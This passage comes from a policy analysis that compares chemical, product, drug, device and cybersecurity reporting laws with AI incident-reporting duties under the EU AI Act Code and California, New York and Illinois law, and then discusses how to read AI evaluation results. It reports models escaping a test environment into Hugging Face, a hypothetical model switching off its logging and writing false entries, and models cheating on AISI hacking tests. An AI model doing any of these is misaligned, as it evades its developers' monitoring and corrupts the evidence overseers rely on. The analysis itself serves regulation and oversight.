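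The Board agreed that the study reasonably supported a conclusion of substantial risk. But EPA had told companies that it was already adequately informed of evidence that merely corroborates a well-established effect. Scientists had known for decades that this form of chromium causes lung cancer, and the new study found a significant effect only at about 20 times the lowest cumulative dose at which an EPA scientist had found one. The official was therefore right, more or less by luck, that Elementis did not have to report the study. Elementis would have had to report it if it had found cancer at a lower dose than earlier research had.

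### Consumer products

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act uses the same standard of evidence but applies it to a weaker claim. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product "contains a defect which could create a substantial product hazard" or "creates an unreasonable ...". The word "could" in the first test is close to the "might" in the strong-reason clause, but it is easier to apply because the hazard must come from a defect, which an engineer can look for in the product.

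The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces the Act. In its rules, CPSC (2019) tells firms not to wait for a serious injury or for certainty, and urges them to report if in doubt. It lists evidence they should evaluate, including quality-control data, independent laboratory results, lawsuits, complaints, and experience with the product in other countries. A firm that reports may deny that its product is defective.

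CPSC's rules on what a firm knows go a little further than EPA's. CPSC treats a firm as having information once it reaches an employee who can be expected to understand its significance. It also presumes that the firm knows whatever it would have learned by checking complaints with due care.

CPSC's timing rule requires a firm to report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. A firm that is truly uncertain may investigate first, but CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* limits this to 10 working days unless the firm can show that it reasonably needs longer. After that, CPSC presumes that the firm has received and considered everything a diligent investigation would have found.

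A product can be dangerous without being defective. CPSC's example is a knife, which can seriously injure someone but has to be sharp to be useful. A kite made of electrically conductive material is defective, even though the material makes it prettier, because it can electrocute the person holding it if it touches a power line.

Complaints can be enough to require a report even when the firm cannot confirm them. Mirama Enterprises, trading as Aroma, sold between 30,000 and 40,000 juicers, and 23 buyers complained that theirs had failed, some describing explosions that threw out shreds of the blade. The company tested the juicers, could not reproduce the fault, and reported nothing. It later accepted that it was liable for not reporting, but argued that it owed no penalty unless the government proved the juicers were defective. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2004 and upheld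 a $300,000 penalty (*United States of America v. Mirama Enterprises, Inc*, FindLaw). The judges reasoned that a report is meant to let the Commission find out whether there is a defect. They also held that the 23 failures were evidence about every identical juicer the company had sold.

The penalties are now much larger. Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) lists recent civil penalties of $12.5 million for Fitbit and $16 million for the furniture maker Bestar. In June 2025 a judge sentenced two executives to more than three years in prison each for failing to report problems with dehumidifiers. According to Cooley's *Compliance Lessons From 1st-Ever Product Safety Sentences* (2025), they were the first corporate executives convicted of failing to report under the Act, and both had appealed.

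### Drug trials

In a drug trial, a patient has often already fallen ill and the uncertainty is about the cause, whereas with chemicals and consumer products the main uncertainty is usually how large the risk is. The US regulation 21 CFR 312.32, *IND safety reporting*, requires the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) to report any "suspected adverse reaction" that is both serious and unexpected. A reaction is suspected when there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it, which the regulation defines as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship between the drug and the adverse event".

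How many cases this takes depends on how often the event happens without the drug:

- One case is enough if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs. Liver injury is one example, and Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, is another.
- One or more cases can be enough if drugs do not commonly cause the event but it is otherwise rare among such patients, as with a ruptured tendon.
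- For events that are common among such patients anyway, the sponsor must analyse the cases together and find that they occur more often in patients who took the drug than in a comparison group.

*New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011) explains that a single case of Stevens–Johnson syndrome would therefore meet the reporting threshold, but a single heart attack in an elderly patient would not.

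The sponsor decides whether an event is "unexpected" by comparing it with the investigator brochure, the document that tells the trial's doctors about the known risks. If the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. The sponsor must also report a clinically important increase in the rate of a listed reaction. Similarly, under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a signatory compares new evidence with what it has already told the AI Office.

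The regulation also covers risks that have not yet harmed a patient. A sponsor must report animal or laboratory findings that "suggest a significant risk in humans exposed to the drug", such as evidence that it causes cancer. Such a finding would ordinarily lead the sponsor to make a safety-related change to the trial, so if a result has led to such a change, it was probably important enough to report.

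Sponsors must report within 15 calendar days of determining that information qualifies. For an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, they have 7 days from first receiving the information. A sponsor could delay the 15-day deadline by putting off its decision, so the regulation separately requires it to promptly review all safety information it has "obtained or otherwise received".

Regulators disagree about how much of this judgement to leave to the company. The FDA, the US drug regulator, said one goal of the 2010 rule was "eliminating uninformative individual case reports". American sponsors should report only when they themselves see a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause. DIA Global Forum's *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide* reports that EU regulators prefer to receive every individual report in which either the sponsor or the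 trial's doctor suspects the drug, because they worry that sponsors might miss a signal.

### Medical devices

Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices is the most useful European product-safety law to compare with the AI Act's wording. Article 87 requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, defined as incidents that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. Unlike AI providers, device manufacturers must therefore report near misses and malfunctions that could still hurt someone.

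The manufacturer must report as soon as it has established that the device caused the incident, or that a causal link is "reasonably possible". The deadline is 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if a patient has died or suffered an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. If the manufacturer is still uncertain at the deadline whether the incident is reportable, Article 87(7) requires it to report anyway. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

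The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities sit, treats a manufacturer as aware as soon as any employee or representative receives the information. Laboratory evidence can also be enough to require a report. The Commission's guidelines under the directives that the Regulation replaced gave the example of an artificial heart valve already on the market that failed early in fatigue testing, creating a risk to public health. The manufacturer had to report that result without waiting for a valve to fail in a patient.

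### Data breaches and cyberattacks

The EU's data-protection and cybersecurity laws require a report only after something has gone wrong, even if nobody has been harmed. Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must notify its national authority of a breach unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons". It must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, and can send the details in stages.

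The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers an organisation aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data (Guidelines 9/2022). The organisation may first investigate for a short period, during which the 72 hours do not run. After an alert about a possible intrusion, it can therefore check whether the intruder reached personal data before the deadline starts to run. If it loses a USB stick with unencrypted personal data, it is aware as soon as it realises the stick is missing, even if nobody can tell whether a stranger has read the data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting the reporting duty to breaches likely to result in a high risk and extending the deadline to 96 hours, so anyone using Article 33 as a benchmark should check the current text.

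NIS2, the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of important services, has a lower threshold for how much damage is needed. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The organisation then reports in stages:

- Within 24 hours it sends an early warning, which states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
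- Within 72 hours it sends a notification with a first assessment of the incident's severity and impact.
- Within a month of that notification it sends a final report.

For cloud companies and some other digital providers, the Commission has set numerical thresholds for what counts as "significant". For example, a cloud service meets the threshold if it is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The Commission also uses the phrase "reasonable degree of certainty" for these companies, and expects them to assess suspicious events promptly. An organisation does not need to know the cause before it sends the early warning.

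Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe incidents that affect a product's security and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. The 24-hour and 72-hour stages are the same as in NIS2. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

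Article 14 has no separate investigation period. The law's preamble excludes flaws found through good-faith testing, so a manufacturer whose own testers find a catastrophic flaw need not report it under Article 14 unless there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it.

| Law | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | Whose knowledge, or what knowledge, counts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
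| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | Information "reasonably supports the conclusion" of substantial risk | No | What a capable employee has obtained or a prudent firm would know | 30 calendar days |
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | The same support for a defect that "could" create a substantial hazard, or for an unreasonable risk | No | What a capable employee has received or due care would reveal | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation |
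| 21 CFR 312.32 | "Reasonable possibility" that the drug caused a serious, unexpected event, or findings of significant risk | For events, yes; for study findings, no | Everything the sponsor has obtained or received | 15 days after determination; 7 days after receipt if fatal or life-threatening |
| Regulation 2017/745, Article 87 | A link between device and incident is established or "reasonably possible" | No, if the incident "might lead" to harm | What the first employee or representative receives | 15 days; 10 or 2 in graver cases |
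| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach, unless it is unlikely to create a risk | A breach, but no further harm | Reasonable certainty after a short investigation | 72 hours |
| NIS2, Article 23 | An incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption, loss or damage | An incident, but no damage yet | For some digital providers, reasonable certainty after prompt assessment | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month |
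| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | "Reliable evidence" of exploitation, or a severe incident | Exploitation or an incident, but no damage yet | What the manufacturer becomes aware of | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |

### What carries over to AI models

Measure 7.6 leaves open whether a provider has the information in a test log that nobody has read, but the American rules on presumed knowledge suggest an answer. Under the same approach, a provider would have the information if one tester had read and understood the log, whatever its managers knew, or if a prudent provider would have read it. A provider that runs tests for dangerous capabilities and leaves the results unopened would clearly be presumed to know them. It would not be presumed to know about one alarming conversation among millions unless its monitoring had flagged it. The AI Office does not have to adopt this rule,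 but it would be odd to hold the maker of a frontier model to a lower standard than the maker of a juicer.

EPA's distinction between the cause of an effect and the size of the risk is also useful. In the June example, in which a model broke into a hospital-sized network, the provider should first make sure that the model did the work, and that the result did not come from a mistake in the test or help from the testers. The provider would not need to estimate how many criminals might use the ability. EPA's treatment of exposure suggests that the graver the possible harm, the less evidence of actual misuse a provider should require. If a released model could help someone cause mass deaths, its availability should count as sufficient exposure.

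A third lesson is that a company may not have to report evidence the regulator already has. Elementis did not have to report because EPA had told companies what it considered itself to know already, and the new study showed nothing worse. An AI provider could fairly make the same argument if its Model Report already described a capability at the level that a new test found. It could not rely on the general belief that advanced AI is dangerous, since that belief gives the AI Office no information about the provider's particular model.

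How a company reacts to a finding can also be evidence. DuPont moved its female workers, and a drug sponsor would ordinarily change its trial. A provider that urgently restricts a feature because of a test result will find it hard to argue later that the result was too weak to matter. But this inference should not be automatic, because that would give companies a reason to avoid easy precautions. The drug regulation sensibly treats a safety-related change as the ordinary consequence of a reportable finding, but excludes routine updates to the brochure.

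The reasoning about the juicers applies even more strongly to models. Everyone who uses a given version of a model uses the same weights, so a way around its safeguards that works for one user will probably work for others until the provider blocks it. And if users keep reporting a dangerous behaviour, their reports still count as evidence even when the provider's testers cannot reproduce it.

A first report under these laws also takes fairly little work. EPA estimated an average of 27 hours for an initial section 8(e) submission, and the NIS2 early warning can be very brief. Updating a Model Report takes much more work before the AI Office sees anything. The AI Office could reduce the delay by inviting short preliminary notices, and providers would be more willing to send them if it promised, as CPSC does in its rules, that they could report without admitting anything.

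### Where the comparison fails

European courts would notice that legislators explicitly covered future harm in other laws, writing "might lead" for medical devices and "capable of causing" for network incidents, but wrote "leads to" in the AI Act. This difference counts strongly against reading the Act's definition of a serious incident to include a warning sign. It does not affect Measure 7.6, which does not require an incident.

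The laws also treat laboratory findings differently. The June result would probably be reportable under an equivalent of section 8(e), because it is a controlled test showing a new and grave effect. It would not be reportable under the Cyber Resilience Act's approach, because no attacker has used the ability. The outcome is least certain under the consumer-product rules. A model that is good at breaking into networks is also good at finding the flaws that defenders need to repair, so its provider could compare it to the knife. EPA's approach of leaving benefits out seems better suited to reporting, because a notification only informs the regulator, which can weigh the benefits when it decides what to do.

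The largest difference is in the tests. The Environmental Appeals Board could compare two chromium studies because both measured workers' cumulative exposure to the same substance and counted lung cancers. A model's ability to break into networks has no agreed unit, and two companies may test it with different tasks, tools and amounts of computing power. It is therefore often impossible to say whether a new result is worse than an old one, as a finding of cancer at a lower dose would be. A company's own risk tier can serve as a benchmark, as DuPont's drinking-water guideline did, but another company may define its tier differently.

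AI providers also mostly lack background rates. EPA knew roughly how much PFOA ordinary Americans had in their blood, and a drug trial usually has a comparison group. Criminals were attacking hospitals long before they had AI models, so a provider that finds three of its customers among this year's attackers cannot tell from that number whether its model caused additional attacks or only helped with ones that would have happened anyway. The harm also depends on a person's actions, and that person might have succeeded with another tool.

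Until better baselines exist, the drug rule for rare events is probably the most useful guide. When a model breaks out of a test environment without being told to, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, other software has no ordinary rate of such events that could account for it. One well-documented case can therefore be strong evidence, while a modest rise in fraud or phishing would need a comparison with the usual rate, which few providers can make.

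## What American state laws on frontier AI require to be reported

Three American states have passed reporting laws for developers of the most advanced AI models, so these laws are closer to the AI Act than the rules on chemicals or juicers are. California's SB 53 already applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws now define a reportable event the same way, and for the most part the definition requires harm.

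### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or have begun to. That is ten times the AI Act's figure. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident", which can be one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
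- harm resulting from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

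Under this definition, a developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft unless someone gets hurt, whereas the EU's Code treats the theft itself as a serious incident. California's legislators deliberately narrowed the bill with amendments that, according to an Assembly committee's analysis, reduced certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm".

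Deception is the only category in SB 53 for which evidence of increased risk is enough to require a report. Suppose a model doing ordinary programming work inside the company switches off the logging of its own actions and writes false entries to hide the gap. It has used deception to subvert monitoring, and because nobody was testing for that, the developer would have to decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If researchers had built a test to see whether the model would tamper with its logs, the same behaviour would not be reportable, however alarming. SB 53 therefore excludes the best-controlled evidence of deception that a developer is likely to have. One reason for the exclusion is that a company that tests for deception would otherwise have more to report than one that doesn't.

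The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only once there has been a critical safety incident, so it is not a general duty to warn. Finding an account with working code for an attack on a hospital is not such an incident, so it starts neither deadline.

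Developers disclose evaluation results to the public or the state by other routes. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must also send the Office a summary of any assessments it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

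Neither route is quick. In the June example, where a better test showed that a released model could break into a hospital-sized network, the developer might not have to tell California anything until its next release. It would have to stop repeating any published claim that the result had made false, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also comply with its own published safety framework, so a large developer that promises in its framework to tell the government about such results could face a penalty of up to $1 million for not doing so, even though SB 53 does not itself require this.

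### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, came much closer to the strong-reason clause. The law firm Willkie (2025) summarised its definition of a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm or an incident that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". In an earlier print of the bill, the New York State Senate had set critical harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. That print listed four kinds of event that could provide the evidence:

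- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- the theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

None of these events had to hurt anyone.

New York's test of "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" seems better than strong reason to believe that a risk "might materialise", because a risk has increased only if something has changed. The New York test also required an incident, so a high score in an evaluation would not have been enough unless, for instance, the model had done something during the evaluation that nobody asked it to do. The test's weakness was its baseline, because a developer could compare the risk with its own earlier estimate or with the risk from models already on the market, and might get different answers.

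Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a weaker law that, like California's, gave companies 15 days to report and covered only incidents that had definitely taken place, according to City & State (2025). Legislative leaders restored the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred, but not the old definition of an incident. In March 2026 Hochul signed a bill that repealed and replaced the earlier text (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*). The new text uses California's four categories of incident (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). It also lowers the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

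Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The earlier print of the bill had almost the same wording, but it covered more situations because it defined an incident by increased risk. Outside the deception category, the amended law requires a reasonable belief that harm has already happened. Measure 9.3 of the Code has the same limit.

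"Reasonable belief" still affects what a company is treated as knowing. In New York, the reporting period starts once the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its managers avoid drawing that conclusion. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room for argument. New York's law has a small drafting flaw. It joins its two starting points with "or", so a developer could claim that the period starts only at its own, later determination. That reading would make the reasonable-belief trigger pointless, so the earlier date should govern.

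Internal-use summaries are due every three months in New York too, but a developer needs the state's agreement to follow a different schedule.

### Illinois' SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same four categories of critical safety incident and the same 72-hour deadline. The 72 hours have only one starting point, when the developer learns facts that establish a reasonable belief, which avoids the problem in New York. The developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

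From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks, published risk summaries and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not cover it directly. But a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and an auditor could find that staff had ignored those procedures. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The process is far too slow to serve as a warning, but it makes leaving bad results unread riskier for a company.

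All three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting regime in place of their own, but not with any other regime. A provider that operates in both the EU and the United States therefore cannot meet any of these duties by filing with the AI Office.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that the three state laws "arguably" would not have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models were apparently seeking the answers to an internal hacking test. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the shared definition makes the analysis the same for all three.

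They dismiss three of the four categories because those require actual harm on a scale, or of a kind, that the breach did not cause. The texts support this for weight theft and loss of control, since nobody was injured. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk probably also excludes the breach, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. This is slightly less clear, since the category refers to "harm" without stating an amount, and one could argue that a small harm counts if it came about in one of the listed ways, such as a cyberattack without human oversight.

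The remaining element is deception. Arnold and Llerena think the models may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its evaluation with stolen answers, but they also point out that the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide anything. The wording makes this element harder to satisfy than Arnold and Llerena suggest, because the model must use deceptive techniques *to subvert* the developer's controls or monitoring. Stolen answers might mislead OpenAI about a test score, but the models got out of the test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which is not obviously deception.

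SB 53's exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a confined environment. Arnold and Llerena cautiously reach the same view.

They consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that an incident with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of mass death. The text of SB 53 supports them less on this element. The deception category does not require any harm, so the small amount of damage should not matter much. The breach also involved two of the three ways the act lists that a model could cause a catastrophe, an unsupervised cyberattack and evading its developer's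 control. California's legislators also directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", one of which is to inform the authorities about "emerging risks". A regulator could reasonably have found this element satisfied.

Their overall conclusion still seems right, mainly because of the deception element. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, the responsible state office, reached the same conclusion. He told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. His statement is not a formal decision, but a developer facing a similar event could cite it.

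Another reporting duty in SB 53 may have applied to OpenAI. If a test inside the company counts as "internal use", which SB 53 does not define, OpenAI had to include any assessment it made of the resulting catastrophic risk in its next periodic summary to the state. Arnold and Llerena warn that such duties give companies an incentive to skip assessments when the law sets no minimum requirements for assessment. SB 53 reduces that incentive a little, because it requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess risks from internal use, and to follow those frameworks.

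Outsiders have little other evidence of how California applies the law. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records act, and the Office's duty to produce anonymised annual summaries begins on 1 January 2027. New York's annual reports start in 2028, and those in Illinois are due by January 2029. The commentator Goryachev writes that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach, though his blog is weak evidence for the details.

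Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that under these laws a developer has to report an event only once it has established that the event involved deception and increased catastrophic risk, when the purpose of a report is to help the government find that out. They would have developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks: unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. This resembles EPA's approach to chemicals, under which a study that only confirms a known effect need not be reported. The difficulty with both approaches is that a company must know what the government already understands. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the categories by regulation as knowledge improves.

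### Comparison with the EU

| Event | AI Act alone | Code (signatories) | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming evaluation result | No incident report | Model Report update, if the result materially undermines the case for acceptable risk | No incident report; large developers may have to include it in a release or internal-use summary |
| Near miss | No incident report | Model Report update, on the same condition | Incident report only if the model deceived its developer and the other conditions of that category are met |
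| Completed harm | Incident report, even for a single death | The same, with more detailed rules | Incident report for injury from weight theft or loss of control, or for catastrophic harm |

Only the Code reliably requires an alarming evaluation result to be reported after a model's release, and even then the AI Office must wait for the signatory's internal approval. The Code also covers the most near misses, although the first version of the RAISE Act would have required many of them to be reported within 72 hours. Without the Code, the AI Act's incident duty covers only harm that has already occurred. The same is true of the state laws, except for the deception category.

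In many cases, the state laws also require much greater harm before a provider must report. Suppose the hospital attack succeeds and one patient dies because an ambulance had to go elsewhere. The provider would have to report the death in the EU if it suspected with reasonable likelihood that its model had contributed, but probably not in California. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model. Even 60 deaths might not be enough, because a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, and here a criminal was directing it.

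The American laws are clearer than the AI Act about models that a company has not released. They apply to a developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model, and they require its incident report to state whether the event was associated with internal use. It is still uncertain whether the AI Act requires a provider to report an incident involving a research model that it never places on the market.

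## Judging evaluation results as evidence of risk

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Before a provider can judge whether a result undermines its case for acceptable risk, it has to know how far it can trust the test and how much of the path to actual harm the test covers.

### From a test result to a harm

A model causes serious harm only if five things are true:

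1. The model has the necessary capability.
2. The model would use it harmfully, or a person would.
3. That person can reach the model, or the model can reach a target.
4. The safeguards fail.
5. The harm that follows is large.

In the hospital case, the provider's test showed that the model could break into a hospital's network, which is only the first link. A month later, the account with working attack code provided evidence of the second and third links. It also showed that the safeguards, the fourth link, had partly failed, because the model wrote the code instead of refusing, although the provider's monitoring caught the user.

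| Evidence | Link it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test, such as an attack on a simulated network | Capability | Whether anyone would use the capability that way |
| Behaviour test, in which the model has a chance to break a rule | The model's own harmful use | Whether it would do the same outside the test |
| Uplift trial, which compares people working with and without the model | Capability, in the form of help to a person | Whether people who want to cause harm would gain as much |
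| Release terms and account records | Access | What people do with the access |
| Attempts by testers to get round the safeguards | Failure of safeguards | Whether attackers would find the same route, and whether monitoring would stop them |
| Modelling of how an attack would unfold | Size of the harm | Whether the attack would happen at all |

The third link can change even if the model stays the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models from several companies. It found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. Still, a capability that only a few vetted customers can use today may be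 available to everyone within a year or so.

A provider does not need evidence for all five links before it has something to report. The link that matters is the one its Model Report relied on. If the report conceded the capability and relied on safeguards, a reliable way around those safeguards matters far more than a new capability test, which changes very little.

### What the test really measured

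The first check on any result is validity. The Code (Samwald et al.) distinguishes internal validity, where the result is accurate for the test setting, from external validity, where it fairly indicates how the model behaves elsewhere.

A common threat to internal validity is contamination, where the answers to a test appear in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is stronger evidence than the perfect score.

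Models also cheat in evaluations. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal of a test. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI examined tried this at least some of the time in its hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. A model that finds the answer key has not shown the skill the test was for, so testers should read the records of successful runs before counting them. But the cheating is itself evidence for the second link, and a provider that just deletes those runs from its results loses that evidence. The AI Office can do some checking itself, because a Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

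Sometimes the fault is in the test environment. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had taken over a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials. Despite the mistake, the test shows that the models can take over such a network from a position partly inside it, but it leaves open whether they could have got that far from outside.

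External validity is harder to judge, because a simulation can be too easy in some ways and too hard in others. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team responding to alerts, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A provider would therefore be wrong to dismiss the result just because the network was artificial.

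### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is the technical work of drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, better instructions or more time. The Code requires evaluators to be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and to give the model the tools it is likely to have when in use. It suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

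An evaluation's result can depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) the tester lets the model process. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens in an attack on a simulated network. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so a tester who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded weaker performance.

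If a model succeeds although the testers barely tried, the provider therefore has no reason to discount the result, because a determined criminal would probably do at least as well. If the model fails under the same conditions, the provider learns little. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI applied this reasoning to Zero Energy and described its results as minimum capabilities rather than upper limits.

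### What ten runs can show

Long tests are expensive, so evaluators often run them only a few times. AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

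Its true success rate need not be 30%. The Wilson interval gives a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with a small sample. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With 3 successes in 10, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The model might succeed as rarely as one time in nine, or more than half the time.

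*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for this result is 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), so the doubling on its own is weak evidence of improvement. The evidence is stronger overall because the newer version also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that network before.

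OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The interval for its success rate is 6% to 51%, which is too wide to show whether it was a weaker attacker than the April version of Mythos Preview. An evaluator can learn more from partial progress than from the success rate, because a run that stops at step 31 of 32 is much stronger evidence of danger than one that stops at step 3, though both count as failures. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed 16.

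Suppose a model fails all ten runs. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time. A tester needs 59 runs without a success to bring the upper bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

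Low success rates matter because an attacker can try again. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval for the April result, ten independent attempts would have a nearly 70% chance of producing at least one success. Failed attempts against a real company might alert its defenders, but AISI's test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. Attempts can also be cheap. Help Net Security puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy at $168.

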